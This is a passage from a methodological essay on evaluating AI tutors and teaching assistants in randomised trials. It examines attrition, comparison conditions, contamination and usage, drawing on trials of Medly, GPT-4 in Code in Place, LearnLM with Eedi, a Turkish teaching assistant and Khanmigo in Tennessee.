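The ten exclusions in the first row are harder to judge. Li and colleagues kept only exams that students took in person under supervision, on paper or on locked-down computers, and did not accept an honour code or a syllabus ban as sufficient. They disclose that they did not pre-register this rule because they had not foreseen the problem. They argue that the rule is necessary because AI help during an exam inflates scores without any extra learning, which is hard to fault as a principle of measurement.

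The rule may also have biased the comparison, depending on when the exam formats were settled. Instructors chose their outcome measures before they knew their assignment. If the exam format was also fixed by then, the exclusion rests on a pre-existing characteristic and does not bias the comparison. The exclusion would introduce bias if having new AI tools made instructors more relaxed about AI in exams. Li and colleagues report twelve versions of the learning estimate, combining three estimators, two levels of aggregation and two ways of calculating the margin of error, but none includes these ten class-terms.

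If AI had no effect in the ten excluded class-terms, including them, weighted by number of students, would lower the class-level estimate from 0.26 to about 0.22 SD by a rough calculation, right at the edge of statistical significance. The estimate would fall to zero only if those class-terms showed a loss of about 1.4 SD, which is implausibly large. So the exclusions could plausibly have decided whether the result was significant, but probably not whether it was positive.

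Consent rules caused a further loss of students within classes. Everyone enrolled in a treated class could use the AI, but instructors had to delete the individual exam scores of students who did not agree to share their data. Instructors could share anonymised scores from untreated classes without consent. The universities' ethics boards required this arrangement, presumably because the untreated students were taking an ordinary course. Consent averaged 79.4% across class-terms, so the student-level analysis lost about a fifth of the treated students and none of the untreated students. If weaker students were more likely to refuse, the bias under the WWC's model would be 0.10 to 0.16 SD in favour of AI.

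The class-level estimate avoids this problem because instructors also supplied each class's average, SD and enrolment, calculated over all students, including those who had refused. Weighted by enrolment, those figures reproduce the student-level regression almost exactly, except that the most extreme 3% of scores at each end cannot be capped. The pre-registration had specified individual data, but the class-level 0.26 is the better estimate. It is also lower than the student-level estimate, as one would expect if consent had inflated the latter.

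### The GCSE science micro-trials

Attrition was more ordinary in small trials that English science teachers ran in their own classes. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) pooled 39 of these trials of Medly, an AI tutoring platform for GCSEs, the exams that English students take at about 16. Medly paid for the evaluation. After a pre-test, an online system randomly assigned each student to half an hour a week of either Medly or revision with other materials. Four weeks later the Medly group scored 0.33 SD higher (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48).

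Of the 929 students who took the pre-test, 644 took the post-test, a loss of 30.7%. The comparison group lost 33.2% and the Medly group 27.7%, a gap of 5.5 points. With 31% lost overall, the largest acceptable gap is 4.0 points under the cautious boundary and 8.0 under the optimistic one, so the trial's attrition rating depends on which boundary a reviewer picks. A reviewer could argue for the optimistic boundary because a month of revision exercises is unlikely to make anyone change schools. But the students lost from the sample stayed at their schools and missed a test that their own teachers gave, and some teachers set Medly as homework. A reviewer who couldn't decide would have to use the cautious boundary and rate the trial as having high attrition.

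The size of the possible error matters more here than the rating. With these response rates, the WWC's model gives a bias of 0.04 SD under the optimistic assumptions and 0.06 under the cautious ones, both small next to 0.33. The bias could also go in either direction. If the students who skipped the post-test were weaker, the comparison group lost more weak students, and the trial understates Medly's effect.

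Harrison and colleagues call this an intention-to-treat analysis. They kept students in their original groups, but the estimate covers only the 69% who took the second test. Losses varied by subject, from 21% in chemistry to 38% in physics. Readers who see "intention-to-treat" in an abstract still have to check how many outcomes are missing.

### When attrition is the result

Attrition is sometimes a trial's most interesting finding. In 2023, Stanford researchers ran a trial in Code in Place, a free online programming course. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *The GPT Surprise*, randomised 5,831 students from 146 countries who were still active after the first week. They gave 3,581 of them access to a GPT-4 chat page inside the course and told them about it by email. Nine days later, everyone could take an optional four-hour exam.

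Of the students with the offer, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of those without it. The 4.3-point difference remains significant after correcting for the study's 15 tests. It is strong evidence about participation because the course recorded whether each student took the exam, so no one is missing from the comparison. Homework completion was lower by a similar amount. The lower participation was unexpected, because earlier experiments in the same course had found that announcing a new feature made students more active.

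The same trial is weak evidence about exam scores because 54% of them are missing. At that level of overall attrition, the limits on the gap between the groups' attrition rates are 0.4 and 2.8 percentage points. Nie and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on how absent students are treated. Among those who took the exam, students with the offer scored 0.9 points higher out of 100. When a statistical model fills in the missing scores using other data about each student, the advantage is 0.7 points. When every missed exam counts as zero, students with the offer score 3.3 points lower, but that mostly reflects the difference in attendance again.

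The paper's title refers to better exam results among "adopters", the 14.2% of students offered GPT-4 who used it. Their estimated gain is 6.9 points (90% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.1), which is not significant after correction for multiple tests. Like any treatment-on-the-treated estimate, it assumes that the offer did not affect students who ignored it. Nie and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but impossible to verify.

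The attendance figures make the assumption doubtful. If the offer had discouraged only the students who went on to use GPT-4, their exam attendance must have fallen by 4.3 ÷ 0.142, or about 30 percentage points. Since 62% of them took the exam, 93% would have had to take it without the offer, in a course where fewer than half of students did. The email almost certainly discouraged some people who never opened the chat, and changing which non-users take the exam also changes their average score. A 2025 conference version, which Li and colleagues cite, has a more careful title, with "may increase" instead of "increased".

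One subgroup showed the opposite pattern. Among 180 students from countries with very low scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index, 42.3% of those with the offer took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without it. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.68).

### Bounds, sensitivity checks and records

The safest way to handle missing outcomes is to calculate the effect under the most extreme values they could have taken. In the GPT-4 trial, exam scores run from 0 to 100. If all the absent students with the offer would have scored 100 and all those without it 0, the offer raised the average by about 53 points. If the reverse is true, the offer lowered it by about 55. These worst-case bounds require no assumptions, but they are too wide to be useful here because more than half of the scores are missing.

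Researchers can get narrower bounds by assuming that a product either only drives people away from the test or only attracts them to it. In the invented school, again, there are 70 scores in the AI group and 80 in the comparison group, and the AI group leads by one point. If the tutor can only drive students away, about ten of the 80 comparison students would have missed the test if assigned the tutor. Nobody knows which ten, so the researchers compare the groups twice, once without the ten highest comparison scores and once without the ten lowest. With normally distributed scores, the effect lies between about −1.4 and +3.4 points, before allowing for chance. Economists call these Lee bounds. They fail if a product drives some students away and attracts others, and the subgroup result for GPT-4 hints that this might happen.

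A sensitivity analysis estimates how unusual the missing people would have to be to overturn a trial's conclusion. Suppose that the absent students in the Medly group gained nothing and would have averaged 11.4 marks out of 35, the same as the comparison students who took the post-test. The absent comparison students would then have had to average about 17 to eliminate the effect. That is possible but unlikely, and it is a better defence of the result than either attrition boundary. Harrison and colleagues recommend specifying such analyses in advance in future trials.

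Nie and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in missing scores. This works only if the scores are missing for reasons the researchers measured, and researchers usually don't measure motivation or free time. The What Works Clearinghouse accepts several such methods but still counts every filled-in outcome as missing when it calculates attrition.

The best remedy is to use outcomes that schools and universities already record, such as grades, state test results and graduation, because these exist even for students who miss the researchers' test. The WWC generally assumes that few such records are missing for students who are still enrolled, although people who move away can be missing from them too. The Medly students will all take their GCSEs anyway, so linking the trial to those results could provide outcomes for many of the 285 who missed the post-test. But a full GCSE covers far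 more than the single topic each student revised, so any effect would be harder to detect. Where privacy rules prevent access to individual records, researchers can ask for averages over everyone in the group, as Li and colleagues did.

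## What the comparison group receives

Even a trial with no dropouts can mislead readers who don't know what the comparison group was doing. An effect is a difference between two conditions, so it can change when the comparison changes, even if the AI system stays the same.

Suppose the 100 students with the invented school's tutor average 61 in June. The school could have given the other 100 students any of the following, with these invented results:

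| Comparison condition | Their average | Tutor's effect | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra exercises with no help | 59 | +2 | Is the tutor better than no help? |
| Usual practice | 60 | +1 | Should the school add the tutor to what it does now? |
| The same software with the AI switched off | 60.5 | +0.5 | Does the AI part contribute anything? |
| Another AI tool | 61 | 0 | Is this product better than its rival? |
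| A human tutor | 64 | −3 | Could the tutor replace a person? |

All five effects are correct. The company could cite the first in its marketing and a teachers' union the last. Averaging the five would not answer any of the questions, which is a problem for meta-analyses of ChatGPT studies.

A head teacher deciding whether to buy an AI tutor mainly needs a comparison with usual practice, but testing whether the AI itself helps requires a comparison with the same software without it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes such an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County Schools. All of them used the maths platform NUMI, and they were randomly assigned to receive support with or without AI. Students with the AI moved more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but did better on the questions they reached. A comparison with usual practice could not have separated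 these effects from those of the platform itself.

### When everyone already has a chatbot

Contamination happens when the comparison group gets some of the treatment, or something close to it. Students in the treatment group may share the trial's tool with friends in the comparison group, but today comparison students more commonly use ChatGPT.

Researchers can keep a comparison group from using AI by supervising it closely. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in supervised sessions, with or without AI. Access to AI raised scores on an immediate, unaided knowledge test by 0.27 SD. The comparison group did work without AI, but no school can supervise its students this closely for a whole term.

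"Usual practice" has changed quickly. Chartered College of Teaching's *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* describes a 2024 trial with 259 science teachers in 68 schools. Very few of them normally planned lessons with generative AI, so the comparison group used almost no AI. *The Classroom AI Reality Check* summarises a more recent survey of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, three quarters of whom used AI to develop teaching resources. BFI's *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026) reports that generative AI reached 90% of American schools within three years. A trial with the 2024 design would now largely compare one way of using AI with another.

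If every AI tool had the same effect $\tau$ on the people who use it, the intention-to-treat effect would be

$$\text{ITT} = (p_T - p_C)\,\tau$$

where $p_T$ and $p_C$ are the shares of the AI group and the comparison group who use any such tool. In the invented school, 75% of the first group used the tutor, which raised users' scores by 1.33 points. If 40% of the comparison students had used an equally helpful chatbot, the average difference would have been 0.35 × 1.33, or about 0.47 points instead of one. Detecting the smaller difference equally reliably would take more than four times as many students.

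Contamination doesn't always shrink the difference between groups, because the tools can have different effects. Suppose the tutor teaches nothing, but the chatbot does students' homework and lowers each user's score by three points. If the tutor draws students away from the chatbot, so that 10% of them use it instead of 40%, offering the tutor raises the average score by 0.9 points. That school would benefit, but a school without chatbots would gain nothing. An official tool could also encourage students to use other chatbots, as the Maryland researchers suspect theirs did.

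Recruiting people who don't yet use the technology can create a different problem, because they may be unusual in other ways. Eedi, a British maths platform, was tested without an AI tutor in a two-year trial where most comparison schools already used another maths platform. Eedi's students still finished 0.30 SD ahead, although 11 of the 20 schools had dropped out by then. For a one-year trial, the company recruited schools with no such platform to get a "clean comparison group". The estimated effect was 0.10 SD, with a confidence interval that included zero. Many of these schools turned out to dislike educational technology, and some teachers put little effort into Eedi while teaching their comparison classes with enthusiasm. People who have still avoided AI in 2026 are probably as unusual as these schools.

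Li and colleagues accepted that students in their 19-university trial would use chatbots, and required instructors to propose more than allowing ChatGPT for homework, such as a homework agent built on the course's own materials. Comparison instructors received the same technical support and AI training as the others while they waited to introduce their tools. The learning gain of 0.26 SD is therefore relative to students who had ordinary access to chatbots and whose instructors had already planned an AI tool. All the comparison instructors introduced their tools the next time they taught, so the comparison lasted one term.

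### The teaching-assistant trial in Turkey

Contamination matters a great deal in a widely reported trial of AI for teachers, because the comparison teachers were free to use other AI tools. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth ran the trial with a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025 and released a draft of their results, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, in June 2026. The trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students for 10 weeks (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*).

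The trial assigned whole subject departments within schools to groups, because colleagues in a department often share materials. Of the 85 departments in 14 schools, some continued as usual, some got an assistant built on GPT-4o and linked to official curriculum materials, and some got the assistant plus weekly emails about their usage. Teachers with the assistant also had an hour of training.

They mostly used it to produce materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, which accounted for about two thirds of conversations. Another 16% concerned support such as feedback or correcting misconceptions. The median conversation had just two prompts.

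Students whose teachers had access reported intrinsic motivation 0.11 SD lower than the comparison group's. They found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Average achievement did not change detectably, but Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that students of lower-performing teachers scored 0.129 SD lower on achievement and 0.183 SD lower on confidence.

These are the effects of giving one particular assistant, with training and sometimes emails, to teachers who could already use ChatGPT, so they don't show how teaching with AI compares with teaching without it. Sungu thinks the results may understate the risks of relying heavily on AI materials, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. They would if the comparison teachers' own AI use was also harmful.

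Motivation fell more where teachers had used AI heavily before the trial, which simple dilution does not explain well. Those teachers would probably have used AI anyway, so the assistant should have changed less for them. They may have adopted it more eagerly, or it may have replaced habits that had worked better.

The motivation result has the advantage of covering all the students. But the researchers did not measure motivation beforehand, and students enjoy some subjects much more than others. With 85 departments, chance differences between the groups could account for part of the 0.11 SD gap. A survey at the start would have helped to detect those differences.

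The loss among weaker teachers' students has attracted more attention but is less well supported. The researchers classed teachers by comparing their students' past performance with that of other teachers' students in the same department. The 193 teachers were spread across 85 departments, an average of 2.3 each, so "lower-performing" often meant behind one or two colleagues. A teacher could also have been classed as lower-performing because they were given a weaker class.

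The exam is another problem. Outside examiners administered it, so lenient marking by the teachers cannot explain the result. But Pedro (2026) points out in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* that scores were remarkably high in both groups. Students who could have handled a harder exam can learn somewhat less and still get nearly full marks. If stronger teachers had more of these students, the assistant could have harmed students of both stronger and weaker teachers while the exam showed a loss only among the weaker teachers' students.

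The claim that AI widens the gap between teachers also requires a test of whether its effects on the two subgroups differ. A significant loss in one subgroup and no significant change in the other do not establish this. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the margin of error for their difference is about 1.4 times as wide as for either one. If the subgroups were about equally large and the average effect was close to zero, the stronger teachers' students must have gained roughly as much as the weaker teachers' students lost, but Kirschner mentions only a possible small gain.

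The trial also had many chances to produce a false positive. Dividing teachers by performance and by earlier AI use, and looking at achievement, motivation and confidence for each group, gives 12 subgroup results. Unless the researchers named the subgroup of weaker teachers in advance, the loss is best treated as a hypothesis for the next trial.

### Comparing packages

The Turkish assistant came with training and emails, so the trial tested all three together. The same problem is more obvious in a well-known physics trial at Harvard. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a custom AI tutor with active-learning classes, where students work on problems during the lesson instead of mainly listening. Students learned significantly more in less time with the tutor, and felt more engaged and motivated.

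The trial had 194 students and a crossover design, in which each group studies one lesson with the AI tutor and another in class. This removes differences between the groups. Suppose group A is better at physics by $g$ points and the tutor package is worth $\tau$ points. When A has the tutor and B is in class, A leads by $\tau + g$. After they swap, B leads by $\tau - g$. The average of the two leads is

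$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\tau + g) + (\tau - g)\bigr] = \tau$$

Differences in difficulty between the lessons also cancel out, because each comparison is within a lesson. This assumes that nothing from the first lesson affects results in the second.

But $\tau$ is the combined effect of everything that differed between the two groups. Students used the tutor alone at home, where they could move quickly through easy material and spend longer on hard steps, while the class met at a fixed time with an instructor and other students. Kestin and colleagues based the tutor on the same teaching principles as the class. However, they had no group that studied at home with the same materials but without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from working at one's own pace.

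Adding that group would have been enough to estimate what the AI contributed at home. Researchers can also randomise each component separately. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* randomised whether students had AI and, independently, whether they had to master each step before moving on, so researchers can separate the two effects.

The 19-university trial has a similar gap. Li and colleagues attribute their positive result, which contrasts with Maryland's, to letting instructors design the AI. However, no class in their trial received a centrally designed tool, and no instructor redesigned a course without AI. The trial supports the package that instructors built, but the explanation for its success is still a reasonable guess.

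### LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message

In the first trial on the Eedi platform of LearnLM, Google's family of models trained further for teaching, the AI tutoring included a qualified teacher. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on this seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When students answered a question wrongly, 91 got a pre-written hint and the other 74 got a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM drafting messages for a human tutor to check.

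Afterwards, students retried the same question and then moved on to the next topic. These are the adjusted success rates:

| Support | Same question again | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic has a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of −1.4 to +12.4 points. The result is promising, but it doesn't establish that the supervised system is better.

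Tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with edits of one or two characters. The trial had no condition in which the AI worked without tutors, but *Research Notes*, from Stanford's SCALE initiative, says the results suggest that AI can be reliable "on its own". If each draft had an independent 23.6% chance of a larger edit, a conversation with five AI messages would have a 74% chance of at least one larger edit. An edit also changes what the student writes next, and therefore what the model drafts after that.

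The tutors who supervised LearnLM found only five factual errors, but 44.3% of their edits adjusted the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after a student had understood or become frustrated. Without a supervisor, some of those students might have given up. The trial did not test what would happen if a school used LearnLM unsupervised.

The comparison with human tutors also involved two teaching styles. The prompt told LearnLM to guide students with questions, whereas Bibi Groot, Eedi's behavioural scientist, suspects that human tutors tended to diagnose the mistake and fix it quickly, according to the company's *AI in Education #7*. Human tutors given the same instruction might have done just as well. The same tutors worked in both conditions, and some said they had learned new techniques from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these when working alone, this contamination would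 have narrowed the gap between the two conditions.

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in spring 2026. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registered a plan for about 1,200 students in 10 UK schools, although Eedi's *Launched* gives the number as 1,525. Each student stays in one of four groups throughout, and the main outcome is an independent standardised maths test. The planned groups are:

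- 225 students with Eedi's standard material and no tutor
- 375 with a supervised AI tutor that has information about the question and the likely misconception
- 375 with the same supervised tutor, plus the student's earlier results, past misconceptions and place in the curriculum
- 225 with a human tutor working alone

The cleanest comparison is between the two AI groups, which differ only in the information the model has about the student. No group has an unsupervised AI tutor, so comparing either AI group with the standard material measures the combined effect of the AI and a human supervisor's attention. With the planned sample sizes and the registered assumptions, the margin of error for the difference between one AI group and the human-tutored group would be roughly ±0.12 SD, so failing to find a difference would not prove that supervised AI and human tutors are equally good. Eedi expected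 results by September 2026 but does not appear to have published them by early December.

Another Eedi trial, registered as *Bridging the Gap*, is planned for the 2026–27 school year. It will also email teaching tips and insights from the platform to all teachers in the treatment group, so it cannot separate the effect of the emails from that of the AI tutor.

### What researchers have to record

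"Students used an AI tutor" is too vague a description for anyone to repeat a trial or judge whether its result applies to another product. Researchers should record at least the following:

- **Model version.** The LearnLM in the first Eedi trial was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its developers already recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone replicating the study. Dates matter too, because a provider can update a model halfway through a term.
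- **Prompts and materials.** Researchers should keep every version of the instructions and a list of what the model could consult. One instructor in the 19-university trial changed the prompt several times because the agent kept giving away answers.
- **Interface.** Eedi's tutor opens only after a wrong answer and stays on one misconception. Maryland's assistant was always available and gave direct answers by default. Two products can share a model and still differ this much.
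- **Human supervision.** The record should cover who checked the messages, how many students each supervisor handled at once, how often they made changes and whether they could end a conversation.
- **Everything else that came with the AI.** This includes training, reminders, extra study time and redesigned lessons, along with which of them the comparison group also received.

Researchers should describe the comparison condition in as much detail as the treatment, including which chatbots people used and what for. Usage logs from the trial's tool don't contain this information, so researchers have to ask both groups the same questions, ideally before the trial as well as during it.

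## Whether the system was used as planned

A trial reveals little about an AI system that hardly anyone opens, as happened at Maryland, even if it describes the system in full detail. TASO (2024), a British evidence centre for higher education, defines implementation fidelity as the degree to which a programme "has been delivered as intended". For software, the definition should also include use, because a school can give every student a login that most of them ignore.

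Suppose the invented school planned three half-hour sessions a week with its AI tutor. Fidelity then has four parts:

- *Delivery* is whether the sessions took place. Exams and assemblies might wipe out a third of them.
- *Dosage* is how much of the tutor each student got, for instance in minutes a week. Two students in the same session can get very different doses.
- *Quality* covers how well the teacher ran the session and how useful the exchanges with the tutor were. A student who spends half an hour asking it for jokes has received the full dosage.
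- *Uptake* is whether students used the tutor when they had the chance.

NCEE (2023), the US education department's evaluation centre, tells researchers to specify the planned content, quantity, mode and quality of each component, and how they will measure fidelity to that plan. Without a target, researchers could describe almost any amount of use as successful implementation.

### What a null result can mean

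If the school's trial finds no difference in June, the tutor may have taught its users nothing, or it may have been a good tutor that few students used. The school needs usage records to tell which. The trial may also have been too small to detect a real gain, in which case the confidence interval would be wide.

Usage records have to include every assigned student, so that those who never logged in count as zeros. If the platform offers ordinary exercises as well as the AI tutor, minutes on the platform are not enough, because a student can practise for an hour without asking the tutor anything. Researchers need to match the chat log to the exercise log and count how often students who made a mistake asked for help. They also need the text of both the students' and the tutor's messages, since a tutor that explains things wrongly could produce a null result despite heavy use.

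A null result is good evidence that the tutor doesn't help if students used it heavily, their conversations with it were sensible, and the margin of error is narrow. If students rarely used it, the result is only evidence about the effect of offering the tutor, though the low use may come from a flaw in the tutor, such as being tedious. Detailed logs cannot replace the comparison between the assigned groups, because comparing heavy users with light users would bring back selection bias.

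### From the offer to the participants

Dividing the effect of the offer by the share of students who used the tutor works only if no comparison student used it. To allow for comparison students who did, we can group everyone in the trial by whether they would use the tutor under each assignment. A share $\pi_c$ would use it only if assigned to it, a share $\pi_a$ would use it either way, perhaps by borrowing a friend's login, and a share $\pi_n$ would never use it. We assume that nobody would use it only if assigned to the comparison group.

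Now assume that assignment affects outcomes only through participation. It then has no effect on the people who always or never take part, because it doesn't change what they do. If $\tau$ is the average effect on the remaining people, the intention-to-treat effect is

$$\text{ITT} = \pi_c\,\tau + \pi_a \cdot 0 + \pi_n \cdot 0 = \pi_c\,\tau$$

The participation rate is $p_T = \pi_c + \pi_a$ in the AI group and $p_C = \pi_a$ in the comparison group, so the difference between the two rates is exactly $\pi_c$. Dividing by it gives the treatment-on-the-treated effect:

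$$\tau = \frac{\text{ITT}}{p_T - p_C}$$

IES's *Estimation and Identification of the Complier Average Causal Effect Parameter* (2009) calls this the complier average causal effect. In the invented school, 75% of the AI group used the tutor. If 5% of the comparison students had used it with borrowed logins and the difference in scores was still one point, the effect on compliers would be 1 ÷ (0.75 − 0.05), or about 1.4 points.

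The division enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the estimate, so it cannot make an unconvincing result convincing.

The assumption that being assigned the tutor affects students only if they use it is often false. If students who skip it benefit anyway, say because their classmates ask better questions, the formula attributes their gains to the students who used it, and the estimate is too high.

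### The Khanmigo trial

Khan Academy, a non-profit website with maths exercises and videos, launched its AI tutor Khanmigo in 2023. The tutor responds with hints and questions and is set up to withhold answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested the website and tutor together over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

Students there who are behind in maths attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, where students could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which included other maths software in 14 of the 18 schools. The researchers assigned 28 of the 53 clusters, each one grade in one school, to Khan Academy and the other 25 to the comparison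 group.

The study originally included twenty schools. The researchers dropped one because a teacher who thought the platform was efficient had moved extra students into the treated grade, and another because it lacked the staff to run remedial maths. A third school was closing and left after the first year. Every school had both treated and comparison grades, so dropping a school removed some of each. When the researchers reconstructed the original groups at the school where the teacher had moved students and put it back in the analysis, the estimate rose only slightly, from 0.040 to 0.043 SD per term.

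Oreopoulos originally registered the trial as *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), with a planned sample of about 3,300 students and English scores as a second primary outcome. The first term analysed had 1,101 students, and the later analysis plan covers only maths.

#### Why students who left stayed in the analysis

Students leave the remedial programme when their scores improve. By the last term, 40% of the sample had left. Oreopoulos and Low still analysed every student who had ever entered, in each later term with test scores.

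If Khan Academy works, it pushes the students who respond best over the programme's exit threshold. An analysis of only the students still in the programme would therefore have left a treated group made up disproportionately of those it helped least. Comparison students faced the same threshold without that push. The baseline scores fit this account. In the full sample, treated students started 0.044 SD behind comparison students in maths, within the 0.05 SD that the What Works Clearinghouse accepts without adjustment, but among students still in the programme they started 0.088 SD behind.

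Missing test scores were a minor problem. About 16.7% of the treated group's records and 16.5% of the comparison group's lacked a score from the beginning or end of the term, a gap far below the Clearinghouse's limits. The groups differed somewhat in reading scores and demographics, but the treated students were the weaker readers, and adjusting for demographics barely changed the results.

#### The effects

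| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat effect on maths, in SD | 0.020 | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Rough 95% margin of error | ±0.07 | ±0.08 | ±0.07 |
| Average share of terms that treated students spent in the programme | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Implied effect of a full year in the programme, in SD | 0.024 | 0.142 | 0.089 |

The effect is statistically significant only in the second year, and the difference between the two years is not significant (p = 0.61). Practice increased in the second year, so the larger effect may be due to better implementation, but it may also be due to chance.

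The registered main outcome was the students' national percentile rank at the end of each term. It rose by 1.3 ranks (p = 0.04, or 0.051 with a method better suited to 53 clusters). This estimate adjusts for earlier scores, which was planned and is the right choice here. Without the adjustment, the raw averages show no gain (−0.2 ranks, with a standard error of 1.3), but that estimate is too imprecise to contradict the main result. The researchers also registered the state's annual maths test as a co-primary outcome, and those results are still to come.

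#### What students did with the tutor

The schedule allowed for more than two hours of remedial maths a week. Treated students practised on Khan Academy for an average of 30 minutes a week, including students who had left the programme and sessions that were cancelled. Students who were still in the programme in the second year averaged about 45 minutes. Khan Academy recommends 30 minutes a week, so students largely practised as planned.

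The tutoring did not happen as planned. Oreopoulos and Low matched every message from 563 treated students in the second year to the exercise the student was working on. About 96% of these students messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it on a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions with a mistake.

Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number or a short phrase, made up 39.4% of all messages. Clicks on suggested prompts made up another 24.2%. Low-effort replies, including "idk" and demands for the answer, accounted for 12.6%, and 9.3% were off-task, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza. The remaining 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The bare answers are hard to interpret, because a student who types "48" may be doing the minimum or using a tutor that asks questions as intended.

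Oreopoulos and Low conclude that low engagement was the limiting factor, and they attribute it more to students' lack of interest than to a defect in the tutor. I would put more weight on the tutor's design than they do if the logs supported that, but low engagement looks the same in the logs whether the tutor was dull or the students were unmotivated.

One small piece of evidence comes from January 2026, when Khan Academy made the chat window open by default. The share of mistakes that students followed with a message did not detectably change.

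Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that Khan Academy has since made Khanmigo appear automatically after a wrong answer and plans to give students credit for redoing a problem with Khanmigo's help. The Tennessee trial ended before schools got this version.

### Why the gain cannot be credited to the AI tutor

Treated students were given the AI tutor, Khanmigo, but they also got exercises matched to their test scores and had to master each skill before moving on. The 0.06 SD is the effect of all of this compared with ordinary remedial maths. No grade in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the tutor's own effect can't be separated from the rest.

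Oreopoulos and Low therefore compare the gain per hour of practice with an estimate for Khan Academy without AI, taken from a study Oreopoulos co-wrote of about 200,000 students. In that study, the gain per hour was 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. At those rates, the 10.8 hours that treated students in Tennessee practised in the second year would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD without AI. Their estimated gain was 0.084 SD.

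Within the treated group, students who mastered more skills also gained more on the test. The number of chats with Khanmigo did not predict gains once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. These are only correlations, but they also suggest that most of the gains came from practice.

The trial can't establish Barshay's claim that the tutor, Khanmigo, "didn't add anything". The margin of ±0.08 SD around the second-year effect could easily hide a modest contribution. The researchers' companion experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, did randomise AI help separately. Its most encouraging results on a delayed test came when students had AI help and also had to master each step, but those gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material they had practised.

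### Sal Khan's case for 0.14

Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, responded to the trial in a blog post, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He reports the 0.06 and 0.08 SD effects and acknowledges that students rarely used Khanmigo, but he wants to "anchor on" 0.14 SD, the implied effect of a full second year in the programme.

He argues that about two in five students had left the programme and stopped using Khan Academy but still counted in the average. He also points out that most comparison students had other educational software, which makes any gain harder to achieve, and that such software rarely helps students like those in the trial.

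The point about students who left is a fair reason to report 0.14 as well as 0.06, because a teacher may want to know what a full year of the programme does for a student who stays. The other two arguments apply equally to 0.06, so they are no reason to prefer the larger number.

Khan also misdescribes where the 0.14 SD figure comes from. He writes that the researchers "isolated only the students who stayed" for the whole second year and found that gain over the comparison group. In fact, they divided the effect on everyone assigned, 0.084 SD, by the participation rate of about 0.61. They did run a separate check across all five terms that kept only students still in the programme. This gave up the randomised comparison, and the estimate was no higher, at 0.039 SD per term against 0.040 for everyone.

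The 0.14 is also based on the assumption that students gained nothing from the programme in terms when they were not in it. A student who learned fractions in the programme in the autumn may well learn more in the spring, after leaving. Oreopoulos and Low therefore call the scaled figure an upper bound if benefits last. If terms outside the programme brought half as much gain as terms inside it, the effect of a full year would be 0.084 ÷ (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.5), or about 0.10 SD. If they brought the same gain, it would be 0.084 SD.

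Choosing the second year affects the estimate even more. The same calculation for both years combined gives 0.089 SD, and the trial provides no firm evidence that the effect differed between years. Scaling also widens the margin of error, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.14 runs from roughly zero to 0.28.

Khan suggests that the true benefit could be even higher if the students who left had stayed and kept up their progress. But comparison students left at a similar rate, so leaving is not in itself a sign that Khan Academy had helped. In an exploratory analysis, students assigned to the programme for the first time in year two gained 0.22 SD, while those in their second year of it gained 0.09 SD. That analysis covers a small and selected group, but it does not support the idea that progress would have continued at the same pace.

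In their analysis plan, *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low wrote that estimates scaled by usage belong "alongside, not instead of" the intention-to-treat effect. They filed the plan in May 2026, when four of the five terms were over. They planned to scale by minutes of practice but not by participation in the programme, so the participation-scaled estimate of 0.14 was not a planned result. A district deciding whether to adopt the programme should start from the intention-to-treat effect of 0.06, which a later section compares with the effects of other programmes.

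### Access without use

In Tennessee, making the session compulsory at least ensured that the practice took place. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials in which even scheduled time did not ensure this. All 355 children had access to the same AI reading platform, which the researchers do not name, and were supposed to use it for two half-hour sessions a week. Each child was randomly assigned to work alone or with a human helper, who encouraged the children and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

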